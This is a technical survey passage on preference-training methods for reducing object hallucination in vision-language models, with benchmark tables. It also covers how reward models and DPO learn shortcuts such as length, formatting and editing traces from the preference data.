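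In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) edit pictures to remove an object that the scene strongly suggests, such as the sink in a bathroom. A program repeatedly detects and masks the object until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing object, the program keeps the picture as a "hallucination-inducing image".

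The preference pairs come from new descriptions of these pictures. As in SENTINEL, the two responses in each pair share their opening and differ in one sentence. The chosen sentence names only objects that the detector finds, and the rejected one names at least one object that it doesn't find. The loss uses the masked picture as its input, so the rejected response is on-policy without further adjustment, because the model has just given it for that same input.

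To test whether natural errors make better training data, Yang, Guo and colleagues compared this procedure with masking objects at random. They also built a benchmark of about 800 masked pictures that had misled every model they tried, and measured how often a model reported the missing object as present. The figures below are for LLaVA 1.5-7B.

| Training pictures | Object HalBench: invented object | AMBER: hallucination | Masked pictures: mentions missing object in description | Masked pictures: says yes when asked about it |
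|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| Random object masked | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Object the model goes on to mention | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 28.1% |

Random masking produced most of the improvement on ordinary pictures. Choosing to mask objects that the model would then invent helped further, especially on the masked pictures. This is direct evidence that a closer match between induced and unprompted errors improves training, although detector-checked sentences seem to account for most of the improvement.

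The gains carried over unevenly to direct questions, which the training did not include. Newer models already made few errors on them. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the missing object in 47.0% of its descriptions but answered yes to only 3.6% of direct questions about it, so it could evidently detect that the object was missing and still mentioned it when describing the scene. Training reduced the two rates to 17.4% and 2.2%.

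Yang, Guo and colleagues explain the method by splitting the odds that a model claims an object is present:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{present} \mid x, v)}{p(\text{absent} \mid x, v)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p(v \mid \text{present}, x)}{p(v \mid \text{absent}, x)}}_{\text{visual evidence}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(\text{present} \mid x)}{p(\text{absent} \mid x)}}_{\text{habit}}$$

Here *x* is the text and *v* is the picture. Suppose the model, from habit alone, would give odds of 9 to 1 that a dining table has chairs, and the picture reduces those odds by a factor of 3. The combined odds are still 3 to 1 for chairs, so the model hallucinates them. Training can fix this by strengthening the visual evidence or weakening the habit.

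If training reduces the habit to even odds, the model favors the correct answer, that the chairs are absent, by 3 to 1. But as in the earlier worked example, it also becomes less likely to report chairs that are present, especially half-hidden ones.

### Separating the causes of hallucination

A developer who wants to match natural errors needs to know what causes them. For this purpose, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built HalluScope, a benchmark with four questions about each picture. For a baseball scene, they are:

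- whether the picture contains a baseball bat, which it does;
- whether it contains a statue, which is absent and has nothing to do with the scene;
- whether it contains a baseball cap, which is absent but would fit the scene;
- "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

Errors on the bat or the statue suggest that the model has trouble seeing, while errors on the third question suggest that it relies on which objects usually occur together. The fourth question is worded as if the cap were there, and the right response is to reject that assumption.

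The program finds the cap by calculating how strongly each absent object is associated with the objects in the picture. For two objects *a* and *b*, it uses pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If caps appear in 10% of pictures, bats in 5% and both in 4%, the ratio is 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.05), or 8, so they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. For each absent object, the program adds up its positive scores with everything in the scene, then picks the object with the highest total that it can confirm is missing. HalluScope has two sets of 3,000 pictures, one using objects that people labelled and the other using objects that a detection model found.

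LLaVA 1.5-7B recognised 94.85% of the present objects and denied 89.17% of the unrelated ones. It denied only 58.50% of the plausible absent objects, and when the question assumed that the object was there, it rejected the assumption in 5.85% of cases. So in at least half of the pictures, the model denied that the object was present when asked directly but accepted a question that assumed it was. Qwen2-VL-7B did better, denying 85.33% of the plausible absent objects and rejecting the false assumption in 57.96% of cases.

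The separation between habit and failures of recognition isn't perfect. A missing cap may be harder to judge than a missing statue because the picture contains something similar, such as a helmet, so some of the errors that Khayatan and colleagues attribute to habit may be failures of recognition. Qwen2-VL-7B also helped to confirm which objects were present, which may inflate its own recognition scores. A grading model counts an ambiguous answer to the fourth question as a rejection, so a model could improve its score by answering vaguely.

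### Inducing errors with hints

Khayatan and colleagues propose HalluVL-DPO, a training method to address false assumptions. They generated 27,400 pictures from text descriptions, instructing the image generator to leave out certain plausible objects, and then used a detector to confirm those objects were missing.

In the basic procedure, the program generates two responses to each question, adding a hint to the question for only one of them. Suppose the question is "What colour is the chair?" If the picture contains no chair, the model usually answers as if there were one, so its answer without a hint can serve as the rejected response. For the chosen response, the program adds a hint that there is no chair. If the picture does contain a chair, the answer without a hint is usually right and becomes the chosen response, while a false hint that there is no chair produces the rejected one.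 The hint is the inducing condition, and training uses the question without it.

The first kind of pair therefore contains an error that the model makes unprompted, but the second kind often doesn't. In one test, LLaVA 1.5-7B accepted every true assumption, so it didn't need training to stop it from denying real chairs. The second kind is still useful, because without it the model could learn to deny every object it is asked about.

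Khayatan and colleagues used three other ways to make pairs:

- Both responses get a hint, one true and one false. With a hint for only one response, Qwen2-VL's chosen descriptions were about half as long as the rejected ones, which gave the model length as a cue.
- The program replaces one sentence of a description, usually a late one, with a claim such as "There is a chair visible in the image", and the model writes the rest.
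- GPT-5 mini changes an attribute in a correct answer, so that blue and white lights become red and yellow. This error comes from another model and involves no hint.

They trained on 20,000 pairs, both with ordinary DPO and with a version that gives a pair more weight, up to three times as much, the more its two answers differ in meaning.

### Which improvements carried over

Khayatan and colleagues compared HalluVL-DPO with SENTINEL, OPA-DPO and their own reconstruction of Antidote, an earlier method for handling false assumptions. They also used CPBench, a test from *Antidote* (2025) in which every question assumes that an object is in the image. In half the questions, the object fits the scene but is absent. The table shows the percentage of correct responses from LLaVA 1.5-7B, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of captions with an invented object.

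| Training | HalluScope: rejects false assumption | HalluScope: denies plausible absent object | HalluScope: recognises present object | CPBench: false assumption | CPBench: true assumption | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.85 | 58.50 | 94.85 | 0.54 | 100 | 53.0 |
| SENTINEL | 4.79 | 65.42 | 92.10 | 1.76 | 100 | 9.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 15.89 | 77.20 | 85.63 | 16.62 | 92.56 | 10.2 |
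| Antidote, tuned settings | 81.78 | 53.90 | 94.85 | 78.51 | 70.54 | 22.2 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 83.54 | 76.50 | 87.35 | 71.22 | 75.54 | 12.0 |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 84.65 | 81.28 | 84.30 | 73.51 | 72.43 | 14.8 |

Training examples that closely match one natural error may not reduce another. SENTINEL trains on real errors in descriptions and nearly eliminates them, but the model accepts false assumptions as readily as before, even though both errors involve claiming that an absent object is present.

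The model trained in the reconstruction of Antidote also learned how to respond to a particular form of question, not whether the object was in the picture. It rejected 81.78% of the false assumptions but denied only 53.90% of the same objects when asked about them directly, so in at least 28% of the pictures it must have treated the object as missing in one answer and present in the other. The weighted version of HalluVL-DPO was far more consistent, but its training data included both forms of question.

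Khayatan and colleagues tested this more directly by removing one type of pair at a time while keeping the total at 20,000. Removing most types mainly affected tests with similarly structured questions, but removing the attribute errors written by GPT-5 mini lowered the results on every benchmark. The most widely useful errors therefore came from another model, contrary to what the argument for OPA-DPO would predict. They may have helped because the two answers in each pair agree that the object exists and differ in a visual detail, so the model can't choose correctly just by denying more objects.

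Data generated by one model also worked for training others. When Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on data from LLaVA, its rejection of false assumptions rose from 58% to 72%, more than half the gain it made with its own data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 64.39% to 75.27% on data from Qwen2-VL-7B. LLaVA also rejected more false assumptions after training on Qwen2-VL's data, but its recognition got worse.

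Newer models may not need this training. Qwen3-VL-7B rejected 81.6% of the false assumptions without it, almost as many as Qwen2-VL-7B did with it (82.83%). Khayatan and colleagues left such models out of the main comparison because their heavier post-training would make the method's effect hard to isolate.

### The cost of overcorrection

Training a model to deny invented objects can also make it deny real ones. On the hardest group of POPE questions, the original LLaVA 1.5-7B said yes to about 80% of the present objects and 10% of the absent ones. After OPA-DPO, it said yes to about 68% and 3%, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Yang, Luo and colleagues report accuracy and precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct). The yes rates given here are calculated from those two figures and the fact that half of the questions concern present objects.

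HalluVL-DPO had a similar side effect. With the weighted version, LLaVA's recognition of present objects fell from 94.85% to 84.30%, and its correct answers to CPBench questions about present objects fell from 100% to 72.43%. The original 100% overstates the model's ability, because it also accepted 99.46% of the false assumptions. After training, it accepted 72.43% of the true assumptions and 26.49% of the false ones. If training had only made it reject more assumptions regardless of the picture, the two rates would have fallen by similar amounts. The model now seems to use the picture to tell true assumptions from false ones, unless the two sets of questions differ in some other way that it can exploit.

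How often the model fails to recognise objects that are present depends partly on the mix of training pairs. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA on 9,000 pairs with strongly differing answers, and separately on 9,000 with moderately differing answers. With the strongly differing pairs, LLaVA denied more of the plausible absent objects (88.95% against 74.82%) but recognised fewer of the present ones (74.65% against 88.40%). More of the chosen responses in those pairs denied an object, so the model learned to answer "no" more often. In the main experiment, they limited this effect by scaling the weights separately for each type of question.

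Khayatan and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile where a false claim does more harm than a missed object. That would suit some uses but not, for example, a system that has to notice pedestrians. They also argue that stronger models lose less accuracy. This holds for simple recognition, where Qwen2-VL-7B's score fell only from 93.32% to 92.03%. On CPBench, however, its rate of correct answers about objects that were present fell from 87.97% to 69.59%.

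## When does the model learn a shortcut instead?

A model can learn a shortcut whenever some feature other than the fault helps predict which response in a pair was rejected. Training then lowers the loss by teaching the model to tell the two kinds of response apart, but it may do little to reduce the errors. In the clearest case so far, a model trained to pick the better answer was right on 99% of new pairs from its own dataset but picked the worse answer in 76% of pairs from another.

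### How much one feature gives away

Curci and colleagues measure a shortcut by the accuracy of a rule that looks at a single feature *f* and ignores everything else. The rule always favours responses that have the feature, or always favours those that lack it, and guesses when the two responses do not differ. If *p_f* is the share of responses with the feature, the rule's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\,p_f(\text{chosen}) - p_f(\text{rejected})\,\right|$$

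Suppose 30% of the rejected answers mention blur, because the model wrote them about noisy pictures, and no chosen answer does. The rule "reject the answer that mentions blur" is always right in those 30% of pairs. In the other 70%, neither answer mentions blur, so a random choice is right half the time, which adds 35%. The cue alone therefore identifies the chosen answer in 65% of pairs, without any information about whether either answer is true.

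Curci and colleagues derive the formula for two responses written independently, but it also holds when one response is an edited copy of the other. The rule gains from pairs in which only one side has the feature and loses from pairs in which only the other side does. The difference between the shares of these two kinds of pairs always equals the difference between the two values of *p_f*, however the responses depend on each other, so the formula also covers masked continuations and GPT-4V's edits.

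Collecting more data in the same way doesn't weaken the shortcut, because the gap between the shares stays the same. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the shortcut. Suppose the model that wrote the chosen responses uses numbered lists in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the model that wrote the rejected ones does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and coding questions, both use lists half the time, and the formula gives 50%. Within each subject it gives 80%, and a language model can use this shortcut because it can easily tell maths from code.

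### When two models write all the data

Curci and colleagues looked for such cues in delta-learning data, where a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. Length was an obvious cue in some of the data. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of response pairs, and the larger Gemma 2 model's was longer in 87%. For two pairs of OLMo 2 models, the larger model's response was longer in only 48% and 44% of response pairs, so length was a weak cue.

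Formatting was much more predictive of which response was chosen. A simple classifier was trained to recognise the chosen responses to school maths problems from 11 formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols around the final answer. It had no information about whether the maths was right. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair.

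The language models also fit these data easily. During DPO, they ranked the chosen response above the rejected one more often with data from a single pair of models than with the original dataset, which has responses from many models and labels from a judge. The gap was about 27%. Yet OLMo2-1B's benchmark scores improved with the original data but not, on average, with single-pair data. We would expect this if the model had learned style from the single pairs.

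The evidence is indirect, because nobody retrained the model without the style cues. Some of the 27% gap may also come from the judge, whose inconsistent labels are harder to fit than labels based only on which model wrote the text.

If the problem is that each of the two models has a recognisable style, using more models should help. Curci and colleagues tested this without a judge. The table shows the change in average benchmark score, in points.

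| Model in training | Single pairs (average) | Seven models | Nine models | Original data with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-model data beat the average single pair for three of the four models, but most of the gap to the original data remained. The seven-model data, which mixed generators from the single-pair experiments, helped less, possibly because each of the seven models wrote only chosen or only rejected responses. Some of the nine models wrote both, so the style of those models could not reveal the label. The nine-model data also came from a different set of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

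### Reference answers against the model's own text

If the model being trained writes both the chosen responses and the induced errors, the two responses in a pair no longer come from different sources, which removes one of these problems. Many methods instead use existing reference answers as the chosen responses, so the sources still differ.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, which scores responses, by fitting a small linear scorer to the activations of an unmodified Qwen3-VL model. They prove that the ideal score has the same form as the reward DPO would learn with unlimited data, so it favours whatever distinguishes the chosen responses, including shortcuts such as length and style.

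In one test, a scorer was trained on pairs of captions for the same pictures, where people wrote the chosen captions and a vision-language model wrote the rejected ones. The scorer was right on 36% of the pairs in a general benchmark for reward models, which is below chance. When it chose among several captions of a picture, it favoured the more hallucinated ones in every setting tested. Human captions may well be more accurate on average, but the scorer evidently learned something about them other than their accuracy.

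Li, Fan and colleagues avoid using a second author for the rejected captions by having a program change one fact in a caption. In a caption about two brown horses by a red fence, the program changes "red" to "blue" and uses the result as the rejected caption. The rest of the wording and the length stay the same, and a single processor core can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. The full recipe also replaces the ends of captions and reorders clauses, which shortens the rejected caption by about 5% in a third of the pairs. Even that small difference may have affected the scorer, since it preferred longer captions for one size of Qwen3-VL and shorter ones for another.

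Random edits may also introduce a cue. If red fences are more common than blue ones, changing "red" to "blue" makes a caption less typical, and a model could do well by preferring the more typical caption. That would strengthen the habit that induced errors are meant to weaken.

### A reward model that learned to spot editing

Amirloo and colleagues found that a model can learn from the traces that editing leaves in a response. They trained reward models on three datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three. In POVID, the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one is GPT-4V's corrupted version of it. In RLHF-V, the chosen response is instead the edited one, a person's correction of a model's answer, and the rejected one is the original. VLFeedback has unedited answers from twelve models, ranked by GPT-4V.

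The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on LLaVA 1.5-7B. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Training data | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| RLHF-V | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VLFeedback | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

A reward model that had learned nothing transferable would score about 0.50 on the other datasets. Scores of 0.24 and 0.12 mean the models had learned rules that usually give the wrong answer there. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the model trained on POVID learned to recognise unedited text. This rule works on POVID, where the unedited answer is always better, and fails on RLHF-V, where it is always worse. The model trained on RLHF-V would have learned the reverse.

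Two further results support this explanation. A reward model built on LLaVA 1.6-7B and trained on both datasets together, which makes editing useless as a cue, scored 0.97 on POVID and 0.68 on RLHF-V. With POVID alone, the same base model had scored 0.34 on RLHF-V. The labels in the two datasets are also consistent about what makes a good answer. When LLaVA 1.6-7B was prompted to compare the two responses in each pair, its choices matched the labels for 93% of POVID pairs and 82% of RLHF-V pairs. Training on POVID alone therefore made the model much worse at judging RLHF-V pairs.

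The reward model trained on POVID also failed when used for reinforcement learning. Amirloo and colleagues tried two common algorithms, and the model's responses collapsed during training with both. Training was stable with the reward model trained on VLFeedback, but that dataset is also larger and more varied, so the absence of an editing cue may not be the only reason.

Yet DPO on the same POVID data improved LLaVA 1.6-7B's POPE score from 86.40 to 88.09 and its MMHALBench-V score from 2.75 to 3.07. One likely explanation is that reinforcement learning scores new answers that the model writes during training. GPT-4V has edited none of these, so a reward model that detects editing can't separate good answers from bad ones, and the model being trained drifts towards whatever scores well. DPO uses only the pairs in the dataset and keeps the model close to its starting point. It can therefore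 still teach the model something useful when the data contains a shortcut.

GPT-4V wrote POVID's errors, and the test did not cover errors induced by hiding the image. But a similar cue is possible there, because when a model continues a correct sentence with the image hidden, the result also combines text from two sources.

### Choosing correctly without the picture

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested the same three datasets by training reward models that never received the pictures. Such a model should do poorly if the labels depend on whether an answer matches its picture. They used a different base model, InternVL2-8B, and tested each reward model on new pairs from its own dataset.

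| Dataset | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

Reward models trained with pictures behaved almost the same as those trained without them. In POVID, one cue appears to be that GPT-4V's errors often added descriptive details the question had not asked for, so a model could learn to reject answers with irrelevant detail. When Li, Wen and colleagues slightly reworded one such pair of right and wrong answers, both kinds of reward model preferred the wrong one.

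A model that scores high without pictures may be relying on the content of the answers rather than their style. For example, if every rejected answer says the dining table has chairs because tables usually have them, a model could learn to reject the most expected object without using the picture. This rule counteracts the default error but risks overcorrection.

Reward models trained with pictures averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from their own dataset, but only 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. To reduce the gap, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the main one and gave more weight to pairs the text-only model failed on, since those are more likely to require the picture. Accuracy on the other datasets rose to 78.5%. Developers can use this method without knowing what the shortcut is.

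### Making the two responses more alike

Researchers disagree about whether editing causes shortcuts or reduces them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, use it to reduce them. A stronger model corrects the rejected response with as few changes as possible, and the corrected version becomes the chosen response. In their example, the correction changes `L[0]` to `L[-1]` in a rejected response about how to get the last element of a Python list. With GPT-4o making the corrections, these pairs raised a small text reward model's accuracy on a general benchmark from 72.7% to 76.8%.

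The complete method also trains on quality scores and on the stronger model's own answers. It raised accuracy from 30.0% to 57.5% on a test of whether superficial features mislead a reward model, but that result does not show how much the edited pairs contributed. Every chosen response in these pairs was edited, as in RLHF-V, so the reward model could have learned to look for corrections. The gain on an outside benchmark suggests it learned more than to look for corrections.

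Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, take the opposite view, that reward models trained on injected errors learn the pattern of the edits and generalise poorly. They draw both responses from the same model. If all its answers to a question are good, they add noise to the image and have the same model answer again, to induce an error without bringing in a different model.

Adding noise to the pictures, together with a step that obtains better answers when all of them are poor, raised accuracy across three benchmarks from 76.1% to 76.9%. The dataset also grew by 14%, so the benefit of the noise itself is uncertain. GPT-5.2 scores every answer against a reference, which guards against labeling good answers as bad just because the picture was noisy, but the labels then require both GPT-5.2 and a reference. The scoring also doesn't prevent the worse answers from mentioning blur.

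### Does subtracting a corrupted run target hallucinations?

A shortcut can also make contrastive decoding look effective. Because this method doesn't change the model's weights, its effect on each answer is easy to measure. In July 2026, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* reported a test of whether the subtraction acts specifically on hallucinations.

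The experimenters gave LLaVA 1.5-7B each of 9,000 POPE questions twice, once with the clean picture and once with a noisy one, and calculated the log-odds of "yes" against "no" for each run. Contrastive decoding shifts the answer by adding the difference between the two runs' log-odds to the clean run's. They then selected the questions that the model had answered "yes" with the clean picture. Of these, 257 were about absent objects and 3,453 were about present ones.

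A correction for hallucination should push the 257 wrong answers towards "no" and leave the right ones alone. The probability that a random wrong answer received a stronger push towards "no" than a random right one was 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. Two other versions of contrastive decoding, one that adds a misleading instruction and one that hides the most useful parts of the image, scored 0.639 and 0.691, but neither was much use as a correction. The instruction moved right and wrong answers by almost the same amount. Hiding parts of the image pushed both towards "yes", though it pushed the wrong ones somewhat less.

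The test could have detected a real effect. An artificial shift, built from a classifier that predicts whether the object is present from the model's activations, scored about 0.89. The test could also detect a selective effect 9 to 24 times smaller than the shifts the three methods produced.

With noise, the shift pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". The noisy picture had therefore made the model *less* inclined to say that an absent object was present. This contradicts the assumption that noise brings out the habit of mentioning expected objects, at least for this model when it is asked directly.

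A push towards "yes" can still raise the POPE score. The model said "yes" to only 41% of the questions, although half of the objects were present. Adding a constant, 0.84, to the log-odds of "yes" for every question raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, while the best of the three contrastive methods reached 85.89%. The constant is the same for every picture, so it can only change how readily the model says "yes". The experimenters chose it using the same questions, which slightly inflates the accuracy, but a single number can hardly overfit 9,000 answers.

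Captions gave a similar result. With noise-based contrastive decoding, 57.2% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an absent object. When the experimenters replaced the shift with random numbers of similar average size and spread, the figure was 51.4%. Always choosing the most likely next token, with no contrast, gave 50.0%.

These experiments test decoding, so they are only indirect evidence about training. DPO would learn a similar subtraction only under ideal conditions that real training does not meet. Adding a single constant to the original model's log-odds would still be a useful comparison for trained models. If it matches the POPE gain from training, that gain is not evidence that the trained model uses images better.

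### Controls that separate a shortcut from a correction

The control that needs the least compute is a classifier that receives only style features, like the one Curci and colleagues trained on formatting. Developers can use it before any compute-heavy training. If it identifies the rejected responses well, the data contain a shortcut, though the language model may not use it. A low score makes a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the classifier can miss cues that nobody thought to list. A text-only model, like that of Li, Wen and colleagues, can detect a wider range of cues.

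To test whether a model uses the cues, Li, Wen and colleagues divided pairs from unfamiliar datasets into those the text-only reward model got right and those it got wrong. The reward model with access to pictures was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Some of those pairs may have been harder, but such a large gap suggests that both models relied on much the same cues.

Matching the lengths of the two responses removes one common cue. In POVID, the chosen response is the longer one in only 31.5% of pairs, so always picking the shorter response would be right up to 68.5% of the time. Li, Wen and colleagues removed test pairs until neither the chosen nor the rejected response tended to be longer. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so these models had learned other cues as well.

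Shuffling the preference labels tests whether an improvement depends on them. The developer swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and trains again, as researchers have done in work on sycophancy. Any improvement that remains cannot come from the labels. But shuffling removes the labels' link to both the fault and the style, so it cannot distinguish a correction from a shortcut. Attaching rejected responses to the wrong questions is more informative, because it keeps their general style but removes their relation to the question. When Cai and colleagues did this with faulty programs, much of the benefit remained.

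The strictest control is to test the model on kinds of error that were absent from training, preferably ones where the suspected cue would lead to the wrong answer. Khayatan and colleagues did this deliberately by leaving out one type of training pair at a time. Amirloo and colleagues' transfer from POVID to RLHF-V was an unintended test of the same kind.

The choice of test also matters, because general reward benchmarks can miss differences in how well scorers judge hallucinations. Li, Fan and colleagues split their edits in half by whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, could detect the change, and trained a scorer on each half. The two scored about the same on a general reward benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. In a later experiment, they retrained a scorer on a model's own captions, using automatic checks to label the errors, and used it to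 choose among new captions. The share of captions with an invented object was 5.1 points lower than the original model's, even though the retrained scorer did worse than the old one on every reward benchmark.

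## Can the corrupted input itself serve as the negative?

Shortcuts such as length, formatting and signs of editing come from differences between the chosen and rejected texts. A developer can remove those differences by keeping one correct answer and pairing it with two pictures, the true one and a corrupted one. Training then makes the answer more likely with the true picture than with the corrupted one. Adding this comparison to ordinary DPO has usually reduced hallucination, though not on every benchmark. However, the model can still learn shortcuts based on the pictures.

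### Removing the pictures from training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*mDPO*, 2024) proposed the comparison after finding that ordinary DPO seemed to make little use of images. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. Training with the images raised Bunny's MMHalBench score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and training without them did about as well or slightly better.

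They concluded that the model had learned which answers to prefer from the text alone. Similarly, Li, Wen and colleagues found that their reward models judged answers almost as well without images as with them. But DPO improved the score by only 0.17 points on a 96-question test, so any effect of the images would have been hard to detect.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, compared LLaVA 1.5's activations for 200 original pictures with its activations for copies that lacked the key content. The two groups largely overlapped, both before and after DPO. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups can overlap even if the activations for each picture change when its key content is removed.

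### One answer, two pictures

Let *m* be the true picture, *m̃* the corrupted one and *x* the question. The first loss below is ordinary DPO, and the second is the one that Wang, Zhou and colleagues added:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid m, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid m, x)}\right)$$

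$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pictures}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid m, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid \tilde{m}, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid \tilde{m}, x)}\right)$$

Only the last term differs. Suppose the correct answer is "a dining table in an otherwise empty room". The second loss falls when this answer becomes more likely with the clear photograph and less likely with a corrupted copy. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.626, as in ordinary DPO. The model does not have to write an answer for the corrupted copy, and "four chairs" does not appear in the loss.

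Because the text is the same on both sides, text features can't lower this loss by themselves. If the model starts to favour short answers regardless of the picture, both ratios change by the same factor and the loss doesn't change. But the full method also includes ordinary DPO, and the model can learn text shortcuts from that.

The loss would also reach 0.626 if the answer's probability stayed the same with the clear photograph and fell to a quarter of its value with the corrupted one. A model could do this by detecting noise or missing patches and avoiding the answer, without getting any better at seeing whether there are chairs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues added a third loss, called an anchor, which falls only when the correct answer becomes more likely with the clear photograph. The anchor reduces this problem but doesn't stop the model from learning to detect noise.

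### Giving the second picture its own answer

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the comparison of pictures does not follow from DPO's own derivation. DPO's reward includes a term, β log *Z*(*m*, *x*), that depends on the picture and the question but not on the answer. It cancels when two answers share a picture. With two pictures, it leaves a constant:

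$$c = \beta \log Z(m, x) - \beta \log Z(\tilde{m}, x)$$

The size of each training step should then depend on the weight σ(−(*u* + *c*)), where *u* is the expression in brackets in the second loss. Leaving out *c* makes this weight σ(−*u*), which is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, when *u* is zero. The full formula would instead give 0.27 if *c* were 1 and 0.73 if *c* were −1. Omitting *c* therefore changes how much each pair counts, but not the direction in which it pushes the model. The value of *c* is also partly a matter of convention, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one picture leaves the best policy unchanged.

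Their alternative, SymMPO, uses two similar pictures, each with its own correct answer. Suppose picture *m* shows a table in an empty room and picture *m′* shows a similar table with four chairs. The correct answers are *y* and *y′*, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(m,y) - r(m,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(m',y') - r(m',y)\big)$$

Each answer is the chosen response for one picture and the rejected response for the other. A model that ignores the pictures and always prefers the same answer gets one comparison right and the other wrong. If both pictures are ordinary photographs, detecting noise doesn't help either.

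The method no longer gets the whole label without extra work, because it needs a correct answer for the second picture. Liu, Song and colleagues used one model to caption each picture and another to compare the trained model's answers with the caption and rewrite those answers.

In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much leaving out *c* hurts performance. A version trained on comparisons of pictures scored 1.97 points below one trained on comparisons of answers when the second picture in each pair was synthetic, and 0.56 points below when it was an edited photograph. The two versions learned from different comparisons, so the missing constant may not explain the gap. The results suggest that comparing pictures works better as an addition to ordinary DPO than as a replacement.

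### Using several rejected pictures

With a single rejected picture, the model may learn only one difference between it and the true picture. If the rejected picture shows a table outdoors, for example, the model can succeed by recognising grass. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MISP-DPO, a method that uses three rejected pictures chosen from a large photograph collection. A small network called a sparse autoencoder breaks down the difference between each candidate and the true picture into a few features, which might correspond to objects, colours or layout. MISP-DPO favours candidates that differ strongly from the true picture and from one another.

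The loss compares the true picture with all three at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{a_i}}, \qquad a_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m_i, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid m_i, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid m, x)}$$

At the start, every *a_i* is zero, so the implied probability of preferring the true picture is one in four. As training continues, the pictures that the model distinguishes least well from the true one influence the update most.

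### Results against ordinary DPO

The table shows MMHalBench scores. Within each row, all the trained versions used the same preference data, apart from the extra pictures and their answers. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the studies used different graders and settings.

| Study | Model in training | Original | DPO | mDPO | Study's own later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 | |
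| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.39 | |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 (SymMPO) |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5-13B | 2.16 | 2.65 | 2.93 | 3.01 (SymMPO) |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 2.78 | 3.29 | 2.99 | 3.51 (MISP-DPO) |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.61 | 4.92 | 5.01 | 5.05 (MISP-DPO) |

Methods that compare images beat ordinary DPO in every case but one. In that case, Li, Wang and colleagues ran mDPO with its original β of 0.1 and their own method with 0.5, so the difference in β may explain mDPO's poor result. MISP-DPO and DPO had the same hallucination rate, 11.46%, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest model in the table.

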